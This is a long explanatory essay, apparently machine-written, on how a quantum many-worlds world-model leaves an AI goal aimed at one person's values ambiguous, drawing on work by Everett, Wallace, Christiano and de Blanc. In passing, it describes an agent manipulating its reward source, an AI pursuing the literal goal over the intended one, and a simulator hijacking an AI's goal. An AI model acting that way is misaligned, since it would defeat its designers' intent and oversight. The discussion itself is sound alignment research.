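# Pointing an AI at one person's values in a branching quantum world

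## Why one person becomes many in a quantum world-model

Some proposals for aligning artificial intelligence (making it pursue what people want) give the AI the goal of doing what one particular person values. That person's values are then the alignment target. To act on this goal, the AI must find the person in its world-model, its internal description of the physical universe. A pointer is a rule that picks out the person, or the person's values, from the world-model.

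A pointer aimed at one person matches only that person in a world-model built on everyday physics, but it may match several in a quantum one. When a measurement has several possible outcomes, the basic equation of quantum mechanics never reduces them to one. If the same equation also governs the measuring device, the room and the people in it, the resulting description contains several versions of the same person in different circumstances. The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett, holds that all of these versions are real. The pointer would then match many people, who may come to want different things.

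### One measurement, step by step

Classical physics describes a particle by its position and momentum. Quantum mechanics replaces these with a quantum state, which can be written as a function that assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every position where the particle might be found. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they have a direction as well as a size, and two of them can reinforce or cancel each other. States can also be added. If an atom can be in the left half of a box or in the right half, then a weighted sum of those two states is also a possible state, called a superposition.

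When a quantum system is undisturbed, its state evolves unitarily, which means that the state at one time determines the state at every other time. This evolution is also linear, which Butterfield (2026), in *The Multiverse*, treats as the basis for everything that follows. If state A would become A′ and state B would become B′, then a weighted sum of A and B becomes the sum of A′ and B′ with the same weights. The Born rule connects the state to experiment by giving the probability of each result as the squared size of its amplitude.

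Take an atom in this state:

√0.9 |left⟩ + √0.1 |right⟩

The brackets mean "the state in which". The amplitudes are about 0.949 and 0.316, and their squares are 0.9 and 0.1. A laboratory that prepared many such atoms and measured each one's position would find about nine in ten on the left.

At noon a device stands ready to check the atom. It will light a green lamp for left and a red lamp for right. A woman called Ada is waiting beside it. The whole arrangement, with "air" standing for everything in the surroundings, has the state

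(√0.9 |left⟩ + √0.1 |right⟩) |lamps off⟩ |air undisturbed⟩ |Ada waiting⟩

A working device must turn |left⟩ |lamps off⟩ into |left⟩ |green⟩, and |right⟩ |lamps off⟩ into |right⟩ |red⟩. That is all "working" means here, and linearity does the rest:

(√0.9 |left⟩ |green⟩ + √0.1 |right⟩ |red⟩) |air undisturbed⟩ |Ada waiting⟩

Almost at once the air and the light in the room respond differently to the two lamps:

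(√0.9 |left⟩ |green⟩ |air G⟩ + √0.1 |right⟩ |red⟩ |air R⟩) |Ada waiting⟩

Then Ada looks:

√0.9 |left⟩ |green⟩ |air G⟩ |Ada sees green⟩ + √0.1 |right⟩ |red⟩ |air R⟩ |Ada sees red⟩

In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026) applies the same steps to an observer of Schrödinger's cat. Each term in the last line has an ordinary Ada looking at an ordinary lamp, and none has her seeing the greenish-red blur one might have expected.

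### Why the two parts stop affecting each other

At least for atoms, we cannot read that last line as a list of things that might have happened, with 0.9 and 0.1 measuring somebody's ignorance. When physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two slits, the pattern on the screen behind is not the sum of the patterns that each slit gives alone, because the two parts of the state interfere.

Suppose that nobody checks the atom in the box, and its two parts spread out and meet on a screen. Consider a spot that the atom would be equally likely to reach from either half of the box. If we simply didn't know which half the atom was in, the relative brightness there would be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. But quantum mechanics adds the amplitudes before squaring, so the brightness is (0.949 + 0.316)² = 1.6 if the parts arrive in step and (0.949 − 0.316)² = 0.4 if they arrive out of step. The interference term is the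 difference from 1, which is +0.6 or −0.6.

Decoherence is why nobody sees lamps or people interfere. It is the process by which parts of a quantum state become unable, in practice, to interfere with each other. The interference term shrinks in proportion to the overlap between the two states of the surroundings, which runs from 1 (the surroundings are the same in both parts) to 0 (they are perfectly distinguishable). If one air molecule, by bouncing differently off the device in the two cases, reduces the overlap to 0.99, a thousand such molecules reduce it to 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 0.00004. A lamp in a room meets a thousand molecules in far less than a billionth of a second. Butterfield gives the example of a speck of dust a tenth of a millimetre across, floating in outer space, which decoheres even under dim starlight.

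Decoherence makes all the probabilities come out as if the lamp were in one state or the other, but both states remain in the sum. Butterfield illustrates this with two plastic transparencies, one of a living cat and one of a dead cat, laid on top of each other. Drawing the air molecules in different places on the two sheets does not make the picture any less blurred. Getting a single cat would require something other than decoherence. If we accept the sum as it stands, there are two cats, each in its own surroundings.

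A branch is a component of the quantum state that behaves like a separate, nearly classical world, though physicists have no agreed exact definition. Its Born weight is the squared size of its amplitude. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, describes branches as forming a tree, in which each later branch grows out of a single earlier one and the surroundings hold a record of the path.

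### Ada's two lives

Ada had decided that morning to choose her next job by the color of the lamp. If it was green, she would take a post at a forest research station in the north, and if it was red, a job on a hospital ward in her own city. She follows through in both branches. Two years later, also in both branches, someone switches on an AI whose goal refers to Ada's values. By then the Ada who saw green wants the AI to protect wild land before anything else, even where that slows medicine down. The Ada who saw red wants medicine first and would give up a good deal of wild land for it.

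Each of them is a copy of Ada, meaning the person as she exists in one branch, with no implication that there is an original elsewhere. Both remember the same childhood and the same noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), in its June 2026 revision, says that a "Lev" (the author's first name) of 2026 shares memories with one Lev of 2020 but with a multitude of Levs in 2030, and that it is meaningless to ask which of the later ones he will be. The Ada in the 0.1 branch also cannot notice that her branch's weight is small. According to the same entry, things feel as heavy and look as bright to a person however small the branch's share. Whether the two branch weights are probabilities, when both outcomes occur, is a separate dispute.

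### How atoms come to matter without a laboratory

The device keeps the example simple, but Ada would divide without one. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so the time they take to become large depends only on the logarithm of their starting size. Even a quantum-scale difference therefore does not take very long to become large.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, worked this out for colliding balls. Quantum mechanics leaves the line along which two billiard balls meet uncertain by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a small fraction of the width of a proton. If the balls have a radius of 2.9 centimetres and travel a metre between collisions, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions the uncertainty is as large as a ball, and the quantum state no longer determines which ball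 takes part in the next one. Reaching that point takes 25 collisions for bumper cars and less than one for molecules of air and water, so Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all the randomness in these fluids is quantum in origin. They extend the argument to a coin toss. Molecules jostling in water make the timing of nerve signals to the hand vary by about a millisecond, which changes the toss by half a turn. They call this a plausibility argument and do not doubt that they have left out significant factors.

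In the atmosphere, small disturbances may grow faster than ordinary chaos would allow. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) distinguishes the familiar butterfly effect from a more severe kind, which occurs in flows with eddies of many sizes. In ordinary chaos, shrinking the initial disturbance lengthens the period in which prediction works, but in the severe kind, further shrinking soon stops lengthening it. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, simulated a simplified model of turbulence in which the heat motion of molecules was the only noise. The smallest eddies became random first, then larger ones. An eddy of size ℓ became random after a time of 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3), where ε is the rate at which the flow loses energy. With their values for air near the ground, this is about two seconds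 for a ten-centimetre eddy and about 17 minutes for a one-kilometre eddy. Whether real fluids behave like the model is an open question. The model's noise is also thermal, so the result bears on branching only if Albrecht and Phillips are right that such noise is quantum in origin.

Estimates for whole weather systems are longer. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) estimates that a disturbance of the air's molecules takes a couple of weeks to create uncertainty about something as large as a tornado in Texas. For chaotic systems in general, Riedel expects a superposition of macroscopically different states after several Lyapunov times, which may be only seconds or minutes. The Lyapunov time is how long a small difference takes to grow by a fixed factor.

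Two years is enough for branches to diverge on any of these figures, but they may differ only in limited ways. A butterfly can determine whether a particular storm happens but, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out, it almost certainly won't change the average frequency of storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that how often worlds split outside a physics laboratory is a complex question, and that not every situation produces many worlds of sizeable weight, since otherwise people could not predict the near future as well as they do. There are surely branches in which rain keeps Ada at home one evening and others in which she goes out and meets somebody, but how much her values depend on such evenings is not a question for physics. If her values rest mostly on temperament and upbringing, nearly all her copies will agree for years and the lamp case is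 unusual, but if a chance meeting can change what she lives for, disagreement among the copies is normal.

### Wallace's case for taking the branches as real

The argument so far assumes that unitary evolution applies to lamps and people as it does to atoms. Wallace argues that physicists already assume this, whatever they say about interpretation. They model measuring devices as quantum systems and treat classical physics as an approximation that emerges from quantum physics. They use the Born rule only where decoherence has removed interference. Many textbooks include a collapse rule, by which a measurement replaces the whole sum with a single term. After decoherence, that rule is a harmless shortcut in calculation.

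Wallace then considers three views of what the quantum state could be. It might record our ignorance of ordinary facts, but interference excludes that. It might describe nothing and only be a tool for predicting measurement results, but then "measurement" has to be a basic notion, whereas modern physics uses quantum mechanics itself to explain how lasers and detectors work. Or it might describe what is physically there. The standard objection is that we never see a lamp that is both green and red. The calculation for Ada answers this by showing that quantum mechanics does not predict that anyone would see one. If the state describes what is physically there, so do both of its terms, and the result is many worlds.

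Wallace objects that none of the rivals reproduces more than a small part of what quantum mechanics predicts, though he does not call them incoherent. The best-developed ones work for slow particles without electromagnetic radiation, and nobody has extended them satisfactorily to quantum field theory, on which most of the confirmed predictions depend. He also lists ways his own argument could fail. His account of what physicists do might be wrong, or quantum mechanics might break down for large objects. Someone might also give up the idea of a description of the world from no particular point of view, or even classical logic.

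That last possibility matters most for Ada. Wallace's argument is strong about what the present theory implies, but people are far larger than anything in which superposition has been tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a superposition of an acoustic resonator with 10¹⁶ atoms, and Ada has roughly 10²⁸. The entry is sympathetic to many worlds but reports that physicists are far from a consensus on it. Butterfield finds the view coherent but does not outright believe it.

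### What becomes of Ada on the rival views

These works are about physics and not about the goals of AI systems, so the consequences for a pointer are inferences from them.

On a collapse theory, there is only one Ada at one o'clock. The sum has collapsed to its first term, with probability 0.9, or to its second, with probability 0.1. A designer writing the goal that morning would not know which Ada the AI will find, but this is the familiar problem that people change in ways nobody can foresee. Dynamical collapse theories, which alter the basic equation so that large systems collapse by themselves, are testable because they predict small side effects, such as slight violations of energy conservation. Experiments have excluded some versions.

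Pilot-wave theory is a harder case. The quantum state never collapses, and it guides particles that have definite positions. After Ada looks, both terms remain in the state, but the particles that make up lamps and people are arranged according to only one of them. Defenders of the theory hold that only the particles correspond to anyone's experience. But a pointer that searched the world-model for anything with Ada's structure would find it twice, once with particles and once without, so the designer would have to restrict the search to the particles. No realistic experiment could tell the designer whether pilot-wave theory or many worlds is correct.

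Other views deny that the quantum state describes the world. QBists take the state to encode an agent's beliefs about what that agent will observe. In an AI built on this view, 0.9 and 0.1 would be the AI's own degrees of belief about a single Ada, so no choice between Adas would be needed. Wallace objects that QBism cannot at present make sense of routine predictions such as the spectrum of hydrogen. The physicist Carlo Rovelli's relational approach gives up the third-person description of the world. The question "Which Ada?" may then have an answer relative to the AI, but not for a designer who tries to write the pointer from outside.

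A designer cannot wait for this dispute to end. The pointer also operates on the AI's world-model, so the outcome would not quite settle how many Adas it finds. If the AI models the universe as a quantum state that never collapses, the pointer will find two Adas in that model even if only one exists in nature.

### Branches and things one is merely unsure about

Some uncertainty in such a world-model comes from missing information rather than branching. For example, the AI may not know whether Ada's grandmother taught her to play chess. The two copies of Ada share that past, so the answer is the same for both, and a letter could settle it. The AI may also not know the millionth digit of π, which is the same in every branch.

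Ignorance and branching can produce the same number but call for different treatment. If an AI gives "Ada wants medicine first" a probability of 0.1 because it lacks information, it is unsure about one woman. More evidence will push that probability towards 0 or 1, and no one will be worse off as a result. If its world-model instead has a branch of weight 0.1 in which Ada wants medicine first, there are two women, and more evidence about Ada won't reduce them to one.

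Philosophers have a third notion, the possible world, which is a complete way things could have been. David Lewis held that all possible worlds are as real as ours. They far outnumber branches, since they include worlds with entirely different laws of physics, whereas the branches all belong to one quantum state under one law. The philosopher Alastair Wilson has proposed that the branches are the possible worlds. Butterfield sees advantages in the proposal but does not endorse it. Albrecht and Phillips bring the two notions closer in another way, by claiming that every probability people use successfully for physical events comes from quantum fluctuations. Even a bet on a digit of π is fair, they say, only because some physical process picks the digit without regard to its value. If they are right, much everyday uncertainty about the future does correspond to differences between branches,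 although any given digit of π is the same in all of them.

When first switched on, the AI may also be unsure which branch it is in. Wallace calls this self-locating uncertainty and expects it to be everywhere in a quantum universe. Before the AI in the red branch reads the laboratory's logbook, it might reasonably assign a probability of 0.1 to "the lamp here was red". Reading the logbook raises that probability to nearly 1, but the Ada at the forest station is still in the world-model, with a weight of 0.9.

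## Which alignment targets need a person to be located

The problem of the two Adas arises when a goal describes a person and leaves the AI to find whoever fits the description. Most AI systems in use today would not run into it, because their makers train them on what people actually wrote, chose and rated, rather than telling them in physical terms who Ada is.

### Feedback comes from whoever is there

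*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that three well-known training methods all assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of what people prefer. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the AI until it scores well. Direct preference optimization does not use a separate reward model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a learned reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences.

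Neither paper discusses branches, but suppose Ada rates an assistant's answers during the two years after the lamp. In the green branch, every rating on the server comes from the Ada who went north. The other Ada's ratings are on a server in the other branch, and decoherence keeps them from having any effect in the green one. "The user" is whoever was at the other end of the connection. If the assistant tried to serve both copies, the Ada rating it would give it low marks wherever the two disagreed.

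*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer only to their own inputs. One is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which maximizes the numbers it receives on a reward channel. However much AIXI's picture of physics changes, that channel remains the same channel, so its goal never loses its meaning. But de Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because we care about the state of the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for it. The agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

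The alternative is a goal about the world itself, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes for agents that learn their world-models from experience. The designer cannot list the objects in a model that has not been learned yet, and so writes descriptions that the right objects will match later, such as "the woman born in this town on this day." In a quantum world-model, two women in different branches match this description equally well.

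### Christiano's hypothetical person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean giving an AI a way to work out what to value instead of a list of values. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the idea into mathematical form in a 2012 essay, known on LessWrong as "Formalizing Value Extrapolation".

The construction starts with a person in a closed room and a record of everything that goes in and everything the person sends out. The simplest program consistent with that record becomes the person's mathematical stand-in. In a hypothetical setting, the stand-in has an extremely powerful computer and a very long time to think. At the end it outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The number can depend on what the AI does, since the stand-in might use the computer to work out how the AI would behave and grade the result.

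All of this is code that would produce the number if it ran for long enough. The AI never has to run it, only reason about what it would output. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, does not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but it is, as far as Christiano knows, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

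Critics have criticized different parts of Christiano's proposal. *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that it formalizes how to hand the work to simulated people but not how they should do it. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* takes its idea from the proposal. A siren world is a future that looks good to everyone who inspects it but is actually terrible, and an unrestricted search through possible futures would eventually find some. *Human Minds are Fragile* questions the first step, finding a simple program that keeps behaving like one particular brain. Small brain injuries can transform a person's moral intuitions, so this may be as hard as writing down values directly. One reply is that a slightly wrong model soon makes wrong predictions, which a longer record would expose.

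Here the recording identifies the person, as a name would, and when it ends matters. If it ends before noon on the day of the lamp, it describes the woman whom both later Adas remember being, and an AI with the recording would have the same evidence about the same person in either branch. If it continues into the afternoon, there are two different recordings, one in each branch.

### The shortest description of Ada may be a universe

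In December 2011, four months before publishing that proposal, Christiano described a problem with any definition that relies on simplicity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Two very different programs could produce the record of Ada in her room.

One program models her brain and must store whatever makes that brain hers, which might take 10¹⁴ bits. The other contains the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, computes everything that follows, and reads the record at a stated address. If the laws and starting state took 10,000 bits and the address 100,000, the second program would be shorter by a factor of nearly a billion. These invented figures show how a rule that favors short programs could select the one that simulates the universe. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*,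 warns that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a human will consist mostly of that description, and we will have learned nothing about the human alone.

Unitary evolution is deterministic, so the warning also applies to a quantum world-model, with a complication. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that simulates our whole universe, including every region of space and every quantum branch. The program contains every copy of Ada, so the address must specify one. In an efficient code, selecting a branch of weight *w* takes about log₂(1/*w*) bits, which is 0.15 bits for the Ada who saw green and 3.3 for the Ada who saw red. But the address must also specify the earlier chance events that led to Ada's existence, and nobody knows how many bits those take. The address might have to store much of what the brain model stored,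 and the universe program would then lose much of its advantage.

The address might also point to a simulation of Ada instead of the real Ada. Suppose that somewhere in the universe an agent with far greater resources simulates Ada's session in the room. The same record then occurs inside the simulation, and the simulator can decide what "Ada" says next, or alter her surroundings without her noticing. If the shortest program reads the record there, the simulator controls the AI's goal. Christiano thought that changes to the complexity measure might fix some of these problems but saw no ready solution to all of them.

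### Pointing at values without stating them

A 2024 post, *The formal goal is a pointer*, argues that nobody needs to evaluate such goals, in answer to the common first objection that no computer ever could. Any AI capable enough to be dangerous will end up with an excellent model of human values, because humans are part of the world it models, but it will lack a reason to act on them. The designer therefore only has to supply a goal that refers to those values, even through a calculation that nobody could carry out. Similarly, we can know that the sum of the first trillion odd numbers is a trillion squared without doing the addition.

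According to the post, if the definition picks out the wrong thing, the AI will recognize what its designers meant but pursue what they wrote. The argument answers the objection about computing power, but it is weaker than it first looks because it depends entirely on the definition picking out the right thing.

One objection in the discussion under the post was that an AI might do serious damage early on, while it understands its goal too poorly to act on it safely but is confident enough to act. The post's author agreed that this needs a separate safeguard. Another objection concerned whose values the goal should point to. The objector asked whether the result would have been good if the person in the room had been Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The author was 60% confident that nearly everyone would arrive at nearly the same values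 if they were rational enough. The objector replied that a person's values may depend on context, so the same person could want different things in an ordinary life than with control of the universe. On this view, it would be better to point the AI at a social process that most people have reason to trust than at one individual's reflections.

Nobody in the discussion mentions branches, but that disagreement matters a great deal for Ada because her two copies are one person in two contexts. If the 60% guess is right, the forest Ada and the hospital Ada would agree after enough reflection, and it would hardly matter which one the pointer picked out. If values depend on context even after reflection, the choice of copy can change what the AI does with the world.

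Another commenter pointed out, drawing on the philosophy of reference, that you can refer to what is in a closed box without knowing what it is, because "the contents of the box I see in front of me" is a good enough description. That description works because "I" and "in front of me" tie it to one speaker in one place. Ada's assistant has such a tie through its server, but a purely mathematical goal has none unless the designer finds a way to write one into it.

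### When a goal outlives its picture of the world

An ontological crisis, in de Blanc's sense, occurs when an agent replaces its model of the world but its goal is still defined in terms of the old one. In de Blanc's example, an agent that switches from classical to quantum physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Classical physics defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but in a quantum model atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

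De Blanc proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's. If *U* scores the old states and a map φ takes each new state *s* to its closest old counterpart, the agent can score *s* as *U*(φ(*s*)). Where no single counterpart fits, φ gives probabilities over several, and the score is the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities. With a good φ and a map in the opposite direction, we can use each model to predict the other. To test this, we translate a state into the other model, apply an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the first model's prediction. The method searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch in both the effects of actions and the sensor readings.

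In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the new end positions matched the old ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position matched each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half.

The method only works for small models with a finite number of states, and the same idea is ambiguous when applied to Ada. Her state after the lamp has no single counterpart in a one-world model, and the natural translation is "green with probability 0.9, red with probability 0.1". Suppose a forest plan scores 10 by the values of the Ada who saw green and 0 by those of the Ada who saw red, and a hospital plan scores the reverse. If we score each branch by the values of the Ada who lives in it and then average,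 the best policy is the forest plan in the green branch and the hospital plan in the red one, for an average score of 10. We could instead use the translation to work out a single set of values for Ada and apply it in every branch. The forest plan then scores 9 and the hospital plan 1 in both branches, so the AI in the red branch protects the forest against the wishes of the only Ada it will ever meet. The original goal doesn't determine which procedure is right, because both give the same result when there is only one Ada.

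A more precise definition would not have prevented this. *Ontology identification problem* describes the task of designing an AI that turns as much matter as possible into diamond, a goal chosen because diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bound to four others. *Ontology identification* considers what would happen if the designers gave such an AI only the classical models of physics from around 1900, although our universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. An AI with a later model can still identify carbon, as atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and it can identify Ada too. But identifying what a word meant does not settle what to do when its referent is found in several branches.

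The general difficulty is called the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) starts from the observation that people care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not about the light hitting their eyes. These inferred things are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and some may correspond to nothing real, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model will predict the world badly, but if it uses a better model, the person's values may no longer refer to anything in it. Wentworth regards this as the main conceptual barrier to alignment. "Ada" is also a latent variable in her designer's model, which assumes there is only one of her. In a branching world, a goal that mentions Ada refers to too many people rather than to nothing, but it fails for the same reason as a goal about ghosts,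 because the person who wrote it was wrong about what exists.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, warns that a good translation between two models may not exist, and would like an AI to fail gracefully in that case instead of acting on the best bad one. Demski also imagines someone whose whole morality rests on pleasing ancestral ghosts and who learns that there are none. Such a person would not trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through. The same caution seems wise for Ada, who would probably have no settled view if asked on the morning of the lamp whether the AI should care about her other copies. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that an encoding of values cannot separate two meanings if the distinction did not exist when someone wrote the encoding.

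Most of what Ada wants still makes sense if the world branches. If she wants her sister to recover from an illness, each copy of Ada has one sister, so it is clear whom the AI beside her should help. Problems arise when the goal refers to Ada from outside her own perspective.

### What a pointer has to settle

None of these works lists the decisions that a branching world-model forces on a designer, but five of them follow from the cases above.

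1. **Division:** what counts as a separate branch, and therefore how many copies there are.
2. **Finding the person:** what in a branch counts as Ada. Christiano's 2012 proposal and the later QACI use recorded data, while another proposal, PreDCA, looks for a running program.
3. **Moment:** at what time to read off her values. The goal could follow her as she changes or use a snapshot, meaning Ada at one stated moment before a given split.
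4. **Weights:** how much each copy counts, if more than one does.
5. **Branches acted for:** whether the AI in each branch serves the copy there (a branch-relative goal) or the AI in every branch serves one combination of all the copies' values (a pooled goal).

Even in a world with one Ada, the AI's designers would have to choose the moment at which to take her values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and coping with a target that changes over time. Branching also creates different targets at the same time.

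An AI can get some of the answers by conditioning on its own records. To do this, it sets aside every part of the quantum state in which its memory differs from what it actually contains, then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Suppose the AI's logbook shows a red lamp. This rules out the green branch, which has weight 0.9. Suppose the red branch later split over a rainstorm, with Ada at home in a part of weight 0.07 and out meeting somebody in a part of weight 0.03. Until the AI learns what happened that evening, it has two candidates, with rescaled weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It can treat these as ordinary probabilities about the Ada it deals with, and it can usually find out which candidate is right by asking her.

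For a branch-relative goal, the records settle the weights and roughly divide the branches by what the AI remembers. They help find the person only if the goal already says how to get from a record to whoever produced it. They don't settle which moment of the person's life to use, since a file on Ada may cover twenty years. They also don't settle which branches the AI should act for. An AI with a pooled goal could learn from the same logbook that it is in the red branch and still give nine tenths of the weight to the Ada at the forest station.

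Even the answers that need no extra work depend on the AI knowing which physical events in its world-model are its own records. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls the rule that connects the two a bridge rule, and objects that an agent learning this rule from scratch would at first find it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot. Sorting the quantum state by the contents of a memory also assumes that the state divides into parts in which that memory has definite contents.

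## Dividing the quantum state into branches

The lamp calculation ended with one term for each Ada because it began with terms labelled "left" and "right". An AI's world-model may have no such labels, only an enormous list of amplitudes for the possible positions of every particle. Riedel describes the resulting problem as a programming task, which is to write a Python script that takes the wavefunction (the quantum state written as such a list) of all the atoms in a place and returns the branches. The input doesn't identify which atoms are drifting in the air and which belong to a coffee cup.

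The script has to choose, because every quantum state is a sum in infinitely many ways. Write |G⟩ for everything in the green branch, including the Ada who saw green, and |R⟩ for everything in the red one. Then define |P⟩ = (|G⟩ + |R⟩)/√2 and |M⟩ = (|G⟩ − |R⟩)/√2. A line of algebra gives

√0.9 |G⟩ + √0.1 |R⟩ = √0.8 |P⟩ + √0.2 |M⟩

Both sides are the same state. The right-hand side also has two terms whose weights add up to 1, but each term contains both Adas. A pointer that works only when each term contains one Ada would be useless here.

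Physicists call this the preferred basis problem. A basis is a set of mutually exclusive states that can be combined to make any other state. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) points out that any basis can represent the state, but not every basis reveals a branching pattern in it. Whether such a pattern exists depends on the basis, the law of evolution, the initial state and the choice of variables, which gives a script something to look for.

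Riedel wants the script's output to have four properties. The branches should form a tree in time, at least until everything reaches thermal equilibrium. Large-scale quantities, such as the density and momentum of matter in a small region, should have nearly definite values in each branch. No feasible measurement should show interference between branches. Each branch should contain only limited entanglement. Things are entangled when they have a joint quantum state but no separate states. |P⟩ and |M⟩ lack the second property because the lamp has no definite color in either.

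### Choosing a system and its surroundings

The standard theory of decoherence provides the simplest procedure. We pick out a system, such as the lamp, and treat everything else as its environment. We then calculate the system's density matrix, a table whose diagonal entries are the weights of the system's states and whose off-diagonal entries measure how strongly those states can still interfere. Finally, we look for the basis in which the off-diagonal entries vanish and stay close to zero.

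In the basis of green and red, the lamp's density matrix has diagonal entries of 0.9 and 0.1. The off-diagonal entry is 0.3 multiplied by the overlap between the two states of the air, and with a thousand molecules this entry falls to about 0.00001. In the basis of "green plus red" and "green minus red", the off-diagonal entry settles at 0.4, so green and red are the right states to use.

Decoherence picks out branches here only because someone has already chosen a subsystem, the lamp. Nelson and Riedel (2017), in *Classical branches and entanglement structure in the wavefunction of cosmological fluctuations*, say that decoherence reduces the problem of finding a preferred basis to that of finding a preferred subsystem. This is progress, since there are far more bases than subsystems, but the subsystem still has to be chosen. Riedel adds that objects come and go, and that the useful variables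 change as the universe cools or winter turns to spring. Choosing them takes human expertise in each case. Weingarten (2021), in *Macroscopic Reality from Quantum Complexity*, asks how much of the state must become entangled with the environment before there are two branches, and exactly when the split occurs. The theory doesn't answer these questions unless someone adds an answer by hand.

The procedure is also circular when used for a pointer. The AI would need to have found Ada to know that she, the lamp and the logbook are the systems to track, but it can find her only after dividing the state. It could guess which objects to track, divide the state, and use the resulting branches to improve its guess, but different first guesses might lead to different branches.

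### Histories that do not interfere

The consistent histories approach does without a fixed division into system and environment. A history is a series of answers to questions about stated times, such as "green at noon, forest station at Christmas". To calculate its share of the state, start with the initial state, keep only the part that fits the first answer, let that part evolve until the second time, keep only what fits the second answer, and so on. Call the result |ψ(x)⟩ for history x. The decoherence functional is the overlap between the results for two histories:

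D(x; y) = ⟨ψ(y)|ψ(x)⟩

A set of histories is consistent if D(x; y) is zero for every pair of different histories x and y in the set. The weights D(x; x) then add up like ordinary probabilities.

The atom that nobody checked fails this test. The histories "left half, then this spot" and "right half, then this spot" interfere, so their weights do not add up to the brightness at the spot. With the lamp and the air in the room, the same two histories pass the test with only a tiny error.

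Far too many sets pass. Three alternatives at each of five times give at most 3¹⁰ conditions, or about 59,000. The state space of an everyday object has something like 10 to the power of 10²³ dimensions, so there are an enormous number of ways to choose questions that meet all the conditions. For example, one can ask whether the universe is in exactly the state that the basic equation gives for this moment. The answer is always yes, so the only history has weight 1 and contains both Adas.

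Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent raised the best-known version of this objection in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* (1996). *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017) recounts that they asked whether a world that has been nearly classical so far must stay that way. They showed that it does in one consistent set, but that in another, incompatible set its later behavior can be very far from classical. Nothing in the approach favors either set. Defenders of the approach usually reply that it gives probabilities within any set you choose and makes no claim about which set is realized.

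Kent also showed that two consistent sets can assign probability 1 to contradictory events. Suppose a particle starts in an equal superposition of three boxes, A + B + C, and a later measurement finds it in A + B − C. One consistent set describes only whether the particle was in box A in between. If it wasn't, its state was B + C, which has no overlap with A + B − C because the two contributions cancel. So in this set, the particle was certainly in A. Another consistent set describes only whether the particle was in B, and the same reasoning shows that there it was certainly in B.

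The physicist Robert Griffiths accepts that such pairs exist in *Comment on "Consistent Sets Yield Contrary Inferences in Quantum Theory"*. But in *Choice of Consistent Family, and Quantum Incompatibility*, he denies that they make the theory contradictory, because one of its rules forbids combining conclusions from incompatible sets. Nelson and Riedel note that physicists have called a principle for choosing among the sets everything from crucial to completely unnecessary.

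Griffiths's rule may well be enough for a physicist who already knows what question to ask, but a designer also has to specify in the goal which set the AI should search for Ada.

### What an exact calculation found

One way to narrow the choice is to allow only questions about slow and coarse properties. A property is slow if it hardly changes while the microscopic details around it scramble, and coarse if it has few possible values compared with the number of dimensions of the state space. The color of a lamp and the city where Ada works are both slow and coarse. In *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, Strasberg, Reinhard and Schindler (2023) tested whether histories of such properties are consistent, without assuming any environment, random noise or special starting point.

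Their model has two identical bodies that exchange energy. The only question in each history is which body has more energy, with three possible answers: the first, the second, or neither. A matrix of random numbers represents the weak interaction between the bodies, a common stand-in for complicated, chaotic systems. Strasberg and colleagues solved the basic equation exactly on a computer for state spaces of 5 to 50,000 dimensions. At each size they ran three random interactions with three random starting states each, and examined histories with two to five times. They measured interference between two histories by

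ε(x; y) = |D(x; y)| / √(D(x; x) · D(y; y))

which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

On average, ε shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of dimensions, which grows exponentially with the number of particles. If 24 particles have 10²⁴ dimensions, in line with the rough figure Strasberg and colleagues use, ε is about 10⁻¹². They also calculated the largest detectable error from treating the histories as classical alternatives. It shrank a little more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.4 instead of 0.5. Histories that differed at four points in time interfered about half as much as those that differed at one.

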